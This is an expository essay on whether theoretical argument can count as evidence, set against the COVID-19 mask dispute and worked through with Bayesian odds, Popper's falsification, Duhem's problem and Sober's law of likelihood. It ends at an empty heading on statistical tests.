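# Can theory count as evidence? Falsification, Bayesian reasoning and the dispute over a priori argument

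## What is being asked when people ask whether theory is evidence?

Scientists, doctors and courts all give observation a special authority, but they also reason all the time about things nobody has yet observed, and they let that reasoning guide what they expect to find. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, have long disagreed about whether they should. The question is whether an argument, without any new observation of the matter at hand, can rationally change how much someone believes a claim about the world.

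Disagreements over face masks in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic often took this form. Suppose a doctor has read the few available trials and found no clear benefit from masks. A physicist thinks masks should help anyway, because an infected person breathes out particles that carry the virus, the particles hang in the air, and someone two feet away breathes some of them in. Judging by what biologists know of other diseases, a larger dose makes infection more likely, so a mask that catches even some of the particles ought to prevent some infections. The doctor answers that this is a theory, and a theory is not evidence.

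She could mean any of three things. The verbal claim is that the word "evidence" should be used only for observations, and the physicist should find another word for what he has offered. The strong claim is that an argument gives no reason to change one's confidence in a statement of fact, so she should be exactly as doubtful after hearing the physicist as she was before. The modest claim is that the argument does give her a reason to change her confidence, but a small one that any decent trial would far outweigh.

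We can tell the three claims apart by asking the doctor what odds she would have offered on masks before the physicist spoke, and what odds she offers now. If she holds the strong claim and lives up to it, the two answers are the same. If she holds the modest claim, they differ a little. If she holds only the verbal claim, they may differ a great deal, but she doesn't call the cause of the change "evidence". People can settle the verbal claim by agreeing on how to use that word. The other two are about how a rational person's beliefs should change, which a definition can't settle.

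### The quarrel about the word

Courts in the United States distinguish argument from evidence by rule. Under the Ninth Circuit's *1.10 What is Not Evidence*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western states, the judge tells jurors that the lawyers' arguments are not evidence but are meant to help them interpret it. A good closing argument may therefore lead a juror to a different verdict on the same testimony, even though the court does not call it evidence.

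Philosophers are less strict, but Thomas Kelly remarks in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evidence* that "evidence" may sound more empirical than "reason to believe", so that it is more natural to call purely philosophical considerations reasons for a thesis than evidence for it. There is little agreement among philosophers about what kind of thing evidence is. Gardiner (2021), in *Evidence*, lists facts, propositions, beliefs, objects and experiences as candidates. Only the objects are things a detective could collect, and the encyclopedia's main entry on evidence emphasizes this mismatch with ordinary talk.

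One online discussion began with a proposal to make "theoretical evidence" a standard phrase for the physicist's kind of reasoning, because people find an idea easier to use once it has a name. The proposer wanted to be able to say that he shifted his view one way on the empirical evidence and then another way on the theoretical evidence. Others suggested "analysis", "deduction" or "priors". One participant objected that we do not call everything persuasive "evidence", and that stretching a word with a settled meaning risks causing confusion.

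So far the dispute is verbal, but two participants also made versions of the strong claim, presenting them as suggestions about terminology. The one who proposed "analysis" thought that merely drawing out what one's evidence already implies should not change one's beliefs. Another said such reasoning should be called no evidence at all, since it is mostly a way to cling to a belief the data have undermined.

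The same slide happens in ordinary arguments. A half-joking post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *don't accuse your interlocutor of making arguments that aren’t rooted in evidence*, recommends avoiding the accusation altogether, because it may mean that the other person has misread the data, that their argument is mainly theoretical and also wrong, or that they have made no argument at all. Once somebody makes the accusation, people discuss what counts as evidence instead of the original question.

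Defining a few terms avoids a dispute over the word "evidence". *Observational evidence* means reports of what someone has seen or measured. *Support* means whatever rationally raises the credence of a claim. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. A *theoretical argument* is reasoning from premises to a claim about the world without a new observation of the matter in question. A theoretical argument is therefore not observational evidence, but these definitions leave open whether it can provide support.

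Medicine has an official version of the modest claim in *The Oxford 2011 Levels of Evidence* (Howick, Chalmers and colleagues, 2011). It ranks systematic reviews of randomised trials highest and puts "mechanism-based reasoning", the kind the physicist offers, on the fifth and lowest level, below case series. A doctor who holds the strong claim is stricter than this ranking, which still includes such reasoning as evidence.

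### Which claims are in dispute

A *hypothesis* is a claim put forward for assessment, such as the claim that masks reduce infection. A *theory* is a connected body of general claims that explains a range of facts, such as the physicist's theory of how particles travel through air. A *prediction* is a statement about what an observer will find, derived from a theory, usually with further assumptions. One prediction here might be that the masked group in a trial will have fewer infections.

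Justification is *a priori* when it is independent of experience, apart from the experience a person needs in order to understand the claim. It is *a posteriori*, or empirical, when it rests on experience, including memory and the testimony of others. Bruce Russell's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the difference with pairs of sentences. Thinking is enough to justify the claim that two plus two equals four, but experience is needed to find out whether two quarts of any liquid added to two more quarts make four quarts. They don't always, because some liquids take up less room once they mix. A priori justification can also be fallible. People who add up a column of figures in their heads have a priori justification for the total, even though a calculator can still show that they made a mistake.

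Two other distinctions are closely related to this one. A proposition is *necessary* if it is true in every way the world could have been, and *contingent* if its truth depends on how the world happens to be. A sentence is *analytic* if it is true because of what its words mean, and *synthetic* if its truth also depends on how the world is. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003), Georges Rey gives "Pediatricians are doctors" as an analytic sentence and "Pediatricians are rich" as a synthetic one, whose truth someone would have to check.

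These three distinctions do not always line up. We seem able to know by reflection that nothing can be red all over and green all over at once, yet being "not green" is no part of the definition of "red". Many philosophers think that water is necessarily H2O, and it took chemistry to find out. Conversely, Saul Kripke argued that when a certain bar in Paris defined the metre, one could know a priori that the bar was a metre long, although heat might have made it longer. People can easily treat the three distinctions as one because arithmetic and definitions seem to fall on one side of each, and facts about the world on the other. Jason Baehr explains in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori and A Posteriori* that it is hard to see how we could learn anything by pure thought about the actual world as compared with other possible ones. The strong claim draws most of its appeal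 from that difficulty.

Someone can know that the metre bar is one metre long without measuring anything, and this truth is contingent, so the strong claim is false if it covers every contingent proposition. But the knowledge comes from the way people fixed the meaning of "metre", and it doesn't help anyone learn about masks or how the bar's length compares with a table's. A sensible defender of the strong claim will concede such cases and keep the rest of the claim.

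The physicist's argument is a posteriori rather than a priori, since its premises about exhaled particles and infectious doses came from measurements, and by the usual convention even one empirical premise is enough. Only the steps from the premises to the conclusion are pure reasoning. This gives the defender of the strong claim a good reply, which one participant in the online discussion made. The argument seems to add something only because people are not *logically omniscient*, meaning they do not already know every consequence of what they believe. Any force it has comes from the old observations. If so, those observations may already have given the doctor reason to change her mind, and she needed the argument to see it. Philosophers remain divided on the harder question of whether reasoning could ever support a contingent claim without any empirical premises.

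### Putting numbers on support

Bayesians, who model credences as probabilities, have an exact rule for how far a credence should move when a person learns something. It is a theorem that goes back to the eighteenth-century cleric Thomas Bayes, and it is simplest in terms of odds: the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A racehorse with odds of 7 to 5 in its favour, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), has a probability of 7/12 of winning. For a hypothesis H and an observation E, the theorem is:

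P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = ( P(E | H) / P(E | not-H) ) × ( P(H) / P(not-H) )

The bar means "given". P(H) is the *prior*, the credence in H before learning E, and P(H | E) is the *posterior*, the credence afterwards. P(E | H) is the *likelihood*, the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true. The first factor on the right, the *likelihood ratio*, is the likelihood divided by the probability of the same observation if the hypothesis is false. The posterior odds are the likelihood ratio times the prior odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

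The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives the example of a home test for COVID-19. Among people with symptoms, the test comes out positive for 94 percent of those who have the disease and 2 percent of those who do not. A positive result is therefore 47 times as likely if the person is infected. If only 2 percent of people in this person's position have the disease, the prior odds are 1 to 49. Multiplying by 47 gives posterior odds of 47 to 49, a probability of about 49 percent. With a prior of 20 percent, the same result would give a probability of 92 percent.

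The test provided equally strong evidence in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the prior. In medicine the prior is often a base rate that somebody has counted. Often, though, there is nothing to count. *Inductive Logic* says that a prior can then properly reflect how simple a hypothesis is, whether its author has rigged it to fit the facts, and whether a reasonable causal mechanism supports it. The physicist described a causal mechanism.

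In the online discussion, someone put invented but useful figures on the mask case. Suppose the trials alone leave the doctor with a credence of 20 percent that masks work, and the physics ought to raise it to 75 percent. Her odds would go from 1 to 4 up to 3 to 1, a factor of 12. The argument would then support the hypothesis as strongly as an observation 12 times more likely if masks work than if they don't. Suppose a large trial then produces a result 100 times more likely if masks do nothing than if they work. A doctor who took the physicist's advice would drop from 75 percent to about 3 percent, and one who ignored it would drop from 20 percent to about a quarter of one percent. The gap between them would shrink from 55 percentage points to less than 3.

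This is the most plausible version of the modest claim, and anyone who makes it concedes a good deal, because people had to decide about masks before any such trial existed. The theorem does not establish that 12 was the right factor, which might have been 1.2. The strong claim is demanding because it requires the factor to be exactly 1 for every theoretical argument about a contingent matter.

Another participant pointed out a mistake people could make with those figures. Someone who considers the physicist's argument after the data can end up at 75 percent whatever the trials found. This happens if they treat 75 percent as the final probability, when the argument supplies only a factor to multiply by, and only once. Considering the argument last is harmless in itself, because the order of multiplication makes no difference.

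### Confirmation and proof

For Bayesians, an observation *confirms* a hypothesis if it raises the hypothesis's probability, however slightly, and *disconfirms* it if it lowers it. This is much weaker than the everyday sense, in which to confirm a suspicion is to settle it. Vincenzo Crupi, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013), contrasts the Bayesian sense with an older one, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called "firmness", in which a hypothesis is confirmed if its probability is high, or at least above one half.

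The home test shows how much the two can differ. If the prior probability of infection is 2 percent, a positive result raises it more than twentyfold, to 49 percent, and so strongly confirms that the person is infected. The same result disconfirms that the person is healthy, lowering that probability from 98 percent to 51, even though the person is still slightly more likely to be healthy than infected.

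To accept a claim is to treat it as settled for some purpose, and how much credence that takes depends on the purpose. Someone who is 49 percent confident that they are ill might well stay home from work without accepting that they are ill. Proof requires still more, because the premises must leave no way for the conclusion to be false. Observations do not prove most claims people care about. The encyclopedia article *Confirmation Theory* explains that people have observed only particular facts, past and present, and that these never logically imply a prediction or an unrestricted general law. Karl Popper went further and held that observations can refute a theory but never make it more probable. On either view, the doctor cannot dismiss the physicist on the ground that he has proved nothing about the next infection, since her trials have not proved anything about it either.

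She can say that he has supplied too little evidence. In conversation, people tend to call something evidence only when there is enough of it to bother with. If she thinks the physics multiplies the odds that masks work by 1.5, her probability rises from 20 percent to 27 percent, and she may naturally report that there is "no evidence" for masks. Most of her listeners will take her to mean that there is none at all, when she means only that there is too little.

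## How does an observation refute a theory?

Neither the doctor nor the physicist can prove anything about the next infection, but a single observation can sometimes prove a general claim false. The Greek philosopher Empedocles thought that semen entering a hot womb produced a boy and semen entering a cold womb a girl. Aristotle's answer appears in *The Logic of Falsification*, a chapter on how scientists have used refutation. Twins who shared a womb would always be of the same sex, he reasoned, and some pairs of twins are a boy and a girl. Logicians call the form of his argument *modus tollens*:

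If P, then Q. Not Q. Therefore, not P.

The form is valid, which means that the conclusion cannot be false if both premises are true. People easily confuse it with *affirming the consequent*, which is invalid:

If P, then Q. Q. Therefore, P.

Even if every pair of twins ever born had been the same sex, Empedocles could still have been wrong, because something other than the heat of the womb might have made them match.

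### Popper's asymmetry

Popper built his account of science on the difference between these two forms. In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of his *Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he points out that no number of white swans justifies the conclusion that all swans are white, but one black swan contradicts it. The asymmetry comes from the logical form of universal laws, which particular facts can contradict but never imply.

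The asymmetry is reversed for claims that something exists. In *Realism and the Aim of Science*, Popper (1996) gives the example of a claim that there is a ceremony whose exact performance forces the devil to appear. One success would verify the claim, but no failure would refute it, since the performers might have left out an essential step.

A theory is *falsifiable*, in Popper's sense, if it is inconsistent with at least one possible report of an observation, whether or not that report is true. His example is a report that a black swan stood in front of the statue of Empress Elizabeth in a Vienna park between 10 and 11 on a particular morning in 1934. No such swan stood there, but the report describes something a passer-by could have seen, so "All swans are white" is falsifiable.

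Popper came to these ideas in Vienna in 1919, while helping the psychologist Alfred Adler work with children. In *Science* (1957), Popper recalls telling Adler about a case that did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained it easily, though he had never seen the child, and said he was sure because of his thousandfold experience. Popper replied that he supposed Adler's experience now included this case too.

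Popper illustrated the trouble with two men, one who pushes a child into the water to drown it and one who dies trying to save a child. A follower of Freud could say that the first man suffered from repression and the second had achieved sublimation, the redirection of an impulse into something admirable. A follower of Adler could say that both men felt inferior, and that the first needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper could think of no human behaviour that either theory excluded. He objected that no observation could count against the theories, so the many observations that agreed with them did not count in their favour either. He did not conclude that the theories were false, and he expected much in them to prove important.

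He contrasted them with Einstein's theory of gravitation, which implied that starlight bends as it passes the sun. Astronomers photographed the stars around the sun during the eclipse of 1919 and compared their positions with those in photographs taken at night. If the stars had not shifted, the result would have immediately cast serious doubt on Einstein's theory.

### The premise that reasoning supplies

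In a modus tollens argument, the observation supplies only the premise "not Q". Somebody has to supply the other premise, "if P, then Q", by deducing what the theory forbids. The eclipse photographs show dots on a plate, and they bear on gravitation only because someone had calculated where the dots ought to be. The size of the predicted shift mattered too. Popper adds in a footnote that classical physics can yield about half of Einstein's effect if light consists of projectiles, so an astronomer who knew only that the stars had moved a little could not have told which theory the observation contradicted.

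The discovery of oxygen shows how much can depend on this step. *The Logic of Falsification* describes Joseph Priestley's test for the quality of air, in which he mixed the air with a gas called nitrous air over water. The two gases formed red fumes, which dissolved, and the total volume shrank. With ordinary air, the volume shrank by at most 40 percent, which happened when he mixed one part of nitrous air with two parts of ordinary air. Antoine Lavoisier tried the test on the gas given off by heated red mercury calx and saw the volume shrink by slightly more than 40 percent. He attributed the excess to experimental error and reported in 1775 that the gas was ordinary air.

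Priestley read the report and deduced that, if the gas was common air, adding more nitrous air should make the percentage shrinkage smaller, down to 30 percent at equal volumes. Instead, the volume kept shrinking as he added nitrous air, until nothing was left at two parts of nitrous air to one of the gas. Lavoisier had the same gas and the same test, and could have refuted his own hypothesis if he had drawn the same consequence from it.

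A defender of the strong claim can accept all this. She can say that Priestley's deduction refuted nothing until he ran the test, and that it only showed what his observation of the gas implied about the hypothesis. This is fair, but it commits her to trusting deductions about matters of fact. If she dismissed the physicist's argument merely because it contained steps of reasoning, she would have to dismiss every refutation too.

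### Duhem's problem

Scientists rarely deduce a prediction from one theory alone. They also need *auxiliary assumptions*, further premises about such things as the instruments, the conditions of the experiment or the other objects involved. Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, drew out what this means for refutation. Let T be the theory, A the auxiliary assumptions and E the prediction:

If T and A, then E. Not E. Therefore, not both T and A.

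The conclusion is equivalent to "T is false, or A is false, or both". Duhem, a French physicist, wrote in 1906 that the experiment shows that at least one of the propositions the physicist used is wrong, but not which.

His main example concerns polarised light, whose waves vibrate in a single direction. F. E. Neumann had assumed that the vibration is parallel to what physicists call the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener deduced from this that two beams crossing in a certain arrangement should produce alternating bright and dark bands. He found no bands and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the brightness of light measures the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that one could instead keep Neumann's hypothesis and take brightness to measure potential energy, which fit the experiment equally well.

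Duhem thought that the logic was much simpler in sciences such as physiology, where an experimenter can often just look. Stephen Hales's experiment on tree sap, which *The Logic of Falsification* presents as an impressive refutation, seems to support him. Some naturalists believed that sap rises through the core of a stem and comes down just inside the bark. Hales cut a gap in the bark of an apple branch and fed water in at the bottom. If the naturalists were right, the upper edge of the gap should have become moist first. After half an hour the lower edge was moist and the upper edge was still white and dry. But Hales had to assume that sap moves in a severed branch, cemented to a tube of water, as it does in a living tree. There was little reason to doubt this, but a determined opponent could have. The logic is the same in Wiener's case, so the difference between the two seems to lie in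 how believable the auxiliary assumptions are.

Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose an illness from symptoms affecting the whole body, rather than a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart and examine each wheel. He had no rule for deciding which assumption to give up and, as Milena Ivanova explains, thought scientists ultimately rely on intuition. But he did not hold that a scientist can save any hypothesis. Joy (1979) argues in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses* that critics have wrongly attributed this claim to him. A prediction may fail because of a false auxiliary assumption rather than the theory, but that does not guarantee that anyone can find other auxiliary assumptions that, together with the theory, imply what the experimenters saw.

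### Uranus and Neptune

In the first half of the nineteenth century Uranus, then the outermost known planet, kept straying from the path that astronomers had calculated for it. The theory, T, was Newton's account of motion and gravitation. The auxiliary assumptions, A, included the assumption that the astronomers had allowed for every body that pulled noticeably on Uranus. The prediction, E, was the series of positions in which Uranus should have appeared. Uranus did not appear in them, so Newton's theory or at least one of the auxiliary assumptions was false.

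According to Arbital's *Bayesian view of scientific virtues*, several theorists suggested that Newton's theory needed a small correction. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams each blamed the auxiliary assumption instead and supposed that there was an eighth planet. They used Newton's theory to calculate, from the way Uranus strayed, where the unknown planet ought to be. In 1846 Johann Galle used Le Verrier's work to search for the planet and found Neptune.

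Declaring Newton's theory refuted before 1846 would have been a logical mistake, because the failed prediction of Uranus's orbit showed only that the theory and the auxiliary assumptions were not all true. Treating the discovery of Neptune as proof of the theory would also have been a mistake, since that would be affirming the consequent. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit, but that planet did not exist.

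### Quine and the whole of belief

Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, extended the problem from groups of hypotheses in physics to everything a person believes. Statements about the world, he wrote, face experience "not individually but only as a corporate body". He pictured human knowledge as a fabric that touches experience only at its edges. When an observation conflicts with the fabric, people have to change something, but they have many choices about what to change. They can keep any statement if they change enough of the others, in extreme cases by saying that the observer was hallucinating or by amending a law of logic. By the same reasoning, no statement is safe from revision, which challenges the idea of a priori justification.

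Quine granted that people do not choose at random which beliefs to give up. They prefer to disturb their other beliefs as little as possible, so someone who walks down Elm Street and sees no brick houses gives up the belief that there are brick houses there and leaves physics alone. Whether people can hold on to any statement therefore depends on what "can" means. Larry Laudan argued, according to an anthology's introduction to Duhem's chapter, that such claims are either true but harmless or dramatic but false. Logic alone never forces anyone to give up a particular belief, but some ways of keeping it may be less reasonable than others. Someone who blames hallucination whenever a prediction fails, for example, will soon have no observations left to rely on.

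### Popper's rules

Popper recognised Duhem's problem, though people often present it as an objection he overlooked. In a passage of the *Logic* that Matt reproduces in a blog post, *Karl Popper on logic of falsification* (2010), Popper says that modus tollens falsifies the whole system from which a prediction was deduced, and no one statement in particular. Popper (1959) also writes in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that "no conclusive disproof of a theory can ever be produced", because a theory's defenders can always say that the results are unreliable or that the discrepancy will disappear as understanding improves. Whether a theory is falsifiable depends on its logical form, but logic does not settle whether scientists should treat it as falsified.

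Popper answered the further question with rules of method, which he compared to the rules of chess. One rule is that scientists should accept a new auxiliary assumption only if it makes the whole system more testable. The assumption of an eighth planet passes, because astronomers could check it by pointing a telescope at the predicted position. Popper's example of an assumption that fails was George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz's hypothesis that objects contract in the direction of their motion. Physicists had introduced it after an experiment failed to detect the Earth's movement through the ether, the medium they thought carried light. Popper said that the hypothesis had no testable consequences of its own. After Adolf Grünbaum criticized this claim, Popper conceded that it did have some, although it was less testable than Einstein's alternative. Popper's mistake shows that his rule also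 depends on reasoning, because scientists have to work out what an assumption implies before they can tell whether it is testable.

Another rule is that scientists should not reject a theory over a few stray reports. They should take it as falsified only when they have found a reproducible effect and a modest hypothesis describing that effect has itself survived testing. Popper thought that such falsifications could be as definite as human fallibility allows. In J. J. Thomson's model of the atom, the positive charge was spread evenly throughout. Ernest Rutherford accepted this model until his students Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden fired alpha particles at thin gold leaf and about one in 20,000 bounced back. Thomson's model did not make this logically impossible, but Rutherford compared the result to a fifteen-inch shell rebounding from tissue paper, and physicists replaced the model.

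### Refutation as a contest between rivals

Popper remarked that scientists usually accept a falsification only once they have a better theory to replace the old one. In *Evidence and Elimination*, Costa (2025) turns this remark into a definition, under which scientists eliminate a theory and its auxiliary assumptions when together they give the data a negligible probability compared with a rival theory and its assumptions. An observation that fits a theory poorly therefore counts little against it until a rival accounts for the observation better.

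Costa works through the case of Uranus, following the physicist E. T. Jaynes. One hypothesis is that the deviations in the planet's path are only errors of measurement. The other is that they also contain the pattern an unseen planet would produce, with a pull of unknown strength. The likelihood ratio in favour of the planet is:

(1 + λ)^(−1/2) × exp( ½ × λ/(1 + λ) × z² )

Here z measures how closely the deviations match the pattern, relative to the errors of measurement. The quantity λ is larger when the hypothesis allows a wider range of possible pulls, or when the data are precise enough to distinguish them. Suppose λ is 100. If z is 5, the ratio is about 24,000 to 1 in favour of the planet. If z is only 1, the ratio is about 6 to 1 against it, even though adding the planet would still improve the fit a little. An adjustable assumption therefore weakens the support for a hypothesis unless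 the data clearly show the pattern, which gives a mathematical form to the suspicion of convenient excuses.

The calculation explains why it was reasonable to believe in the planet before Galle saw it, but both hypotheses it compares assume Newton's theory. Costa concludes that Newton's theory with the extra planet was far more probable than any rival. A comparison with measurement error cannot establish that, because it doesn't show how well a modified law of gravity could have matched the same deviations.

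Costa also presents the account as completing Popper's, but Popper would probably have objected. He denied that successful predictions make theories even probable, and his rule about reproducible effects does not require a rival theory, for good reason. If a theory's predictions keep failing by much more than expected, its users have grounds for thinking that the theory or an assumption used with it is wrong, even if nobody has yet thought of a replacement.

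### How certain a refutation can be

A failed prediction refutes the combination of a theory and its auxiliary assumptions. To conclude that the theory itself is false, one has to be confident of everything else in the argument. Keat and Urry make this point about the observation, arguing that nobody can be more certain from the test that the theory is false than that the prediction failed. Confidence in the auxiliary assumptions and in the deduction limits the conclusion in the same way.

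The theory must be false if the deduction is correct, the prediction really failed and the auxiliary assumptions are true. Suppose that, after seeing the result, a scientist has a 5 percent doubt about each of these conditions. The probability that at least one of them fails is then at most 15 percent, so she should be at least 85 percent confident that the theory is false. She has to use her doubts from after the result because a failed prediction is often a reason to trust the auxiliary assumptions less, as it was with Uranus. Bayesians have a method for dividing the blame between the theory and the auxiliary assumptions. Whatever the division, a mistake in the deduction would undermine the refutation as completely as a faulty instrument would.

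All of this applies to theories that forbid something. The physicist's theory of masks only makes it less likely that masked people in a trial will fall ill as often as everyone else. It does not forbid that result, so the doctor cannot use modus tollens against the theory, however good her trial is.

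## What replaces modus tollens when a theory only makes an outcome unlikely?

The doctor might try a weaker version of modus tollens. If masks work, a large trial probably won't find as many infections among masked people as among everyone else. The trial did find as many, so masks probably don't work. Her argument has this form:

If H, then probably not E. E. Therefore, probably not H.

This argument is a fallacy, although it looks like a slightly less certain version of a valid one. Suppose a fair lottery has a million tickets and one winner, and ticket 482,113 wins. If the lottery was fair, that ticket probably wasn't going to win, because it had one chance in a million. It did win, so by the doctor's reasoning, the organisers probably cheated. But some ticket had to win, and the same reasoning would lead to that conclusion whichever ticket it was.

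Requiring a much smaller probability before rejecting a theory doesn't help. The biologist Richard Dawkins once proposed rejecting any theory of how life began on Earth that gave the event a probability below 1 in 100 billion billion. He took 100 billion billion as a rough upper limit for the number of suitable planets in the universe. But if a fair lottery had more tickets than that, each ticket's chance of winning would be below his limit, so the same rule would reject the true theory that the lottery was fair after every draw.

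### Why improbability alone proves nothing

In *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning*, the philosopher Sober argues that modus tollens has no probabilistic counterpart. Modus ponens ("if P then Q; P; therefore Q") does have one. If someone's credence in Q given P is high, and she learns P and nothing else relevant, her credence in Q should become high. But if she instead learns that Q is false, her credence in P need not become low.

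However, even very good theories give low probabilities to long runs of events. Suppose a theory gives each of a hundred independent events a probability of 90 percent, and all hundred happen. The theory could hardly have done better, yet it gave the whole run a probability of only about 1 in 38,000. Sober's own example is a theory that a roulette ball has a 1 in 38 chance of landing on double-zero on each spin. Suppose 3,800 spins produce exactly 100 double-zeros, the number expected under the theory. The theory still gives that exact sequence of results a probability of about 1 in 10^201, far below Dawkins's limit.

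The bare probability of a set of results means little, because it depends on how finely someone describes them. Under the original theory, the probability of getting 100 double-zeros in some order is 4 percent, but the probability of the exact sequence is almost nothing. One might reply that nobody cares about the exact sequence and that 4 percent is a reasonable probability. Sober answers that people should judge a theory by everything they have observed, not by a summary of it. Comparing two theories removes the problem. If the rival theory is that double-zero comes up once in 19 spins, the results favour the original theory by about 80 trillion to 1, whether one uses the exact sequence or only the total.

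Sober also argues that an observation a theory makes improbable need not lower the theory's probability. He uses an example from the statistician Richard Royall. A man owns two urns. In one, 2 percent of the balls are white, and in the other only 0.0001 percent are. His valet brings him one of them, and he draws a white ball. That is improbable even if he has the first urn, but it is 20,000 times as probable from that urn as from the second, so he should become much more confident that he has the first.

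Sober concludes that evidence is comparative. An observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first than under the second, a principle philosophers call the *law of likelihood*. He makes an exception when a theory implies that an observation is impossible, because making that observation would rule the theory out whatever the alternatives are.

This explains when people should be suspicious of a lottery result. A fair draw is equally unlikely to pick ticket 482,113 whoever owns it. If the owner is a stranger, the hypothesis that the organisers fixed the draw for somebody or other makes the result no more probable than a fair draw does, since nobody could have said beforehand whom they would choose. If the owner is an organiser's brother, the hypothesis that they fixed it for him makes the result almost certain, and the likelihood ratio is about a million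 to one. Someone who had thought there was one chance in 10,000 of such a fix should now think it about 99 percent probable.

Sober's main target was the biochemist Michael Behe, who argued that natural selection was very unlikely to produce certain complicated biological systems and that a designer must have made them. Sober replies that even if Behe were right about natural selection, he would still need to say how probable those systems are if somebody designed them. We can do this for mousetraps because we know what people want and what they can make, but nobody has independent information about the goals and abilities of Behe's designer. Behe could stipulate that the designer wanted exactly what we see, but a defender of natural selection could add a similar stipulation to his own hypothesis.

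The doctor's argument becomes valid if she adds one premise, that her prior credence in H is no higher than her prior credence in E. By Bayes' theorem:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

If P(H) is no greater than P(E), the posterior can be no greater than P(E | H), which is low. That premise is far from true in the lottery, because people were confident that the draw was fair but gave ticket 482,113 only one chance in a million. The premise also depends on the rival hypothesis, because the doctor can't know how probable E was without knowing how probable it was if H is false.

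### Refutation by degrees

Bayes' theorem includes ordinary falsification as an extreme case. It helps to write out the probability of E in full, as Wallmann and Kleiter, in *Degradation in Probability Logic*, do:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / ( P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | not-H) P(not-H) )

If H rules out E, then P(E | H) is zero, so the numerator and the posterior are zero too. This is modus tollens, and it holds whatever the prior, provided that E had some chance of happening if H is false. If P(E | H) is slightly more than zero, the posterior is usually slightly more than zero as well, and it rises smoothly as P(E | H) increases.

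Suppose a doctor who has accepted the physicist's argument is 75 percent confident that masks work. She then reads about a trial in which the masked group had at least as many infections as the other group. If masks do nothing, chance alone decides which group does worse, so the probability of this result is about 50 percent. If masks work, the probability of this result depends largely on the size of the trial, because chance could easily hide a real benefit in a small trial but almost never would in a very large one.

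| Probability of the result if masks work | Likelihood ratio | Credence afterwards that masks work |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 75% |
| 25% | 1/2 | 60% |
| 10% | 1/5 | 38% |
| 5% | 1/10 | 23% |
| 1% | 1/50 | 6% |
| 0.1% | 1/500 | 0.6% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

No real trial reaches the bottom row, because a finite number of people can always be unlucky. For a similar reason, Popper accepted that probability statements are not strictly falsifiable. But the doctor can get as close to the bottom row as she likes. Ten independent small trials like the one in the second row, each with the same disappointing result, would lower her confidence from 75 percent to about 0.3 percent. She could remain confident after a single strong result if her prior were high enough. With a prior of 99.9 percent, the result in the 1 percent row would leave her at 95 percent.

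The essay *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* scores a theory by the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happened. The less likely the theory made the outcome, the more points it loses. It loses 10 decibels if it gave the outcome a probability of 10 percent, and 20 if it gave it 1 percent. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so if a theory gave the outcome no chance, no later success can make up the loss. Because the scores are logarithms, the total is the same whether one scores a series of predictions separately or as a single prediction of the whole series.

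A theory that gives every outcome some probability can still lose to a rival on the evidence. The essay compares probability to a lump of clay that has to be divided among the possible outcomes, so putting more on one leaves less for the others. Take a light that flashes red, blue or green. A cautious theory gives each colour a third, and a bold one gives red 90 percent and the others 5 percent each. Neither theory forbids any colour. If the light flashes red nine times and blue once, the blue flash favours the cautious theory by nearly 7 to 1, but each red flash favours the bold theory by 2.7 to 1. Together, the ten flashes favour the bold theory by more than 1,000 to 1.

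Popper complained that no behaviour could count against Freud's theory or Adler's. On the Bayesian account, a theory that fits every outcome equally well becomes less probable relative to any rival that predicted what happened. Popper's bold theories could be refuted outright, but a theory can also be bold to a degree, by making some outcomes unlikely without ruling them out.

### A constraint that does hold

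The mathematician Carl Wagner found a probabilistic relative of modus tollens that is valid, in a paper called *Modus Tollens Probabilized*. Let F be the result that a hypothesis H leads people to expect, such as fewer infections in the masked group. Suppose someone's credence in F given H is a, and her credence that F is false is b. Then:

P(H) ≤ the smaller of (1 − b)/a and b/(1 − a)

The proof uses two inequalities. F is at least as probable as F and H together, so 1 − b is at least a × P(H). Likewise, not-F is at least as probable as not-F and H together, so b is at least (1 − a) × P(H). Dividing the first by a and the second by 1 − a gives the two limits. In *Inference in Conditional Probability Logic*, Pfeifer and Kleiter (2006) state the result in a form that also applies when a or b is given only as a range.

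Suppose the doctor thinks that, if masks work, next year's trial has a 95 percent chance of finding fewer infections. She is also 90 percent confident that the trial won't find fewer infections. So a is 0.95 and b is 0.9. The first limit is 0.1/0.95, or about 0.105. The second is 18, which excludes nothing because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. Her credence that masks work therefore can't consistently be higher than about 10.5 percent. If she says it is 50 percent, she has made a mistake somewhere, and the physicist can tell her so before the trial starts.

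This seems to contradict Sober. Suppose the trial finds no fewer infections. The doctor is now certain that F is false, so b is 1 and the first limit appears to be zero. Yet a doctor who began 75 percent confident that masks work, and who gave this result a probability of 5 percent if they do, should end up 23 percent confident, as in the table.

It is a mistake to keep using 0.95 for a, because that was her credence in F given H before the trial. Now that she knows F is false, she should think it false whether or not masks work, so a has fallen to zero. Wagner's limits apply to the credences one person holds at one time. For example, a doctor who expects next year's trial to fail must already doubt that masks work. Sober was denying that someone can infer a low credence for a hypothesis from an observation and a conditional credence held before it alone. A doctor surprised by this year's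 trial therefore has to use Bayes' theorem to find out how much to doubt that masks work.

### Statistical tests

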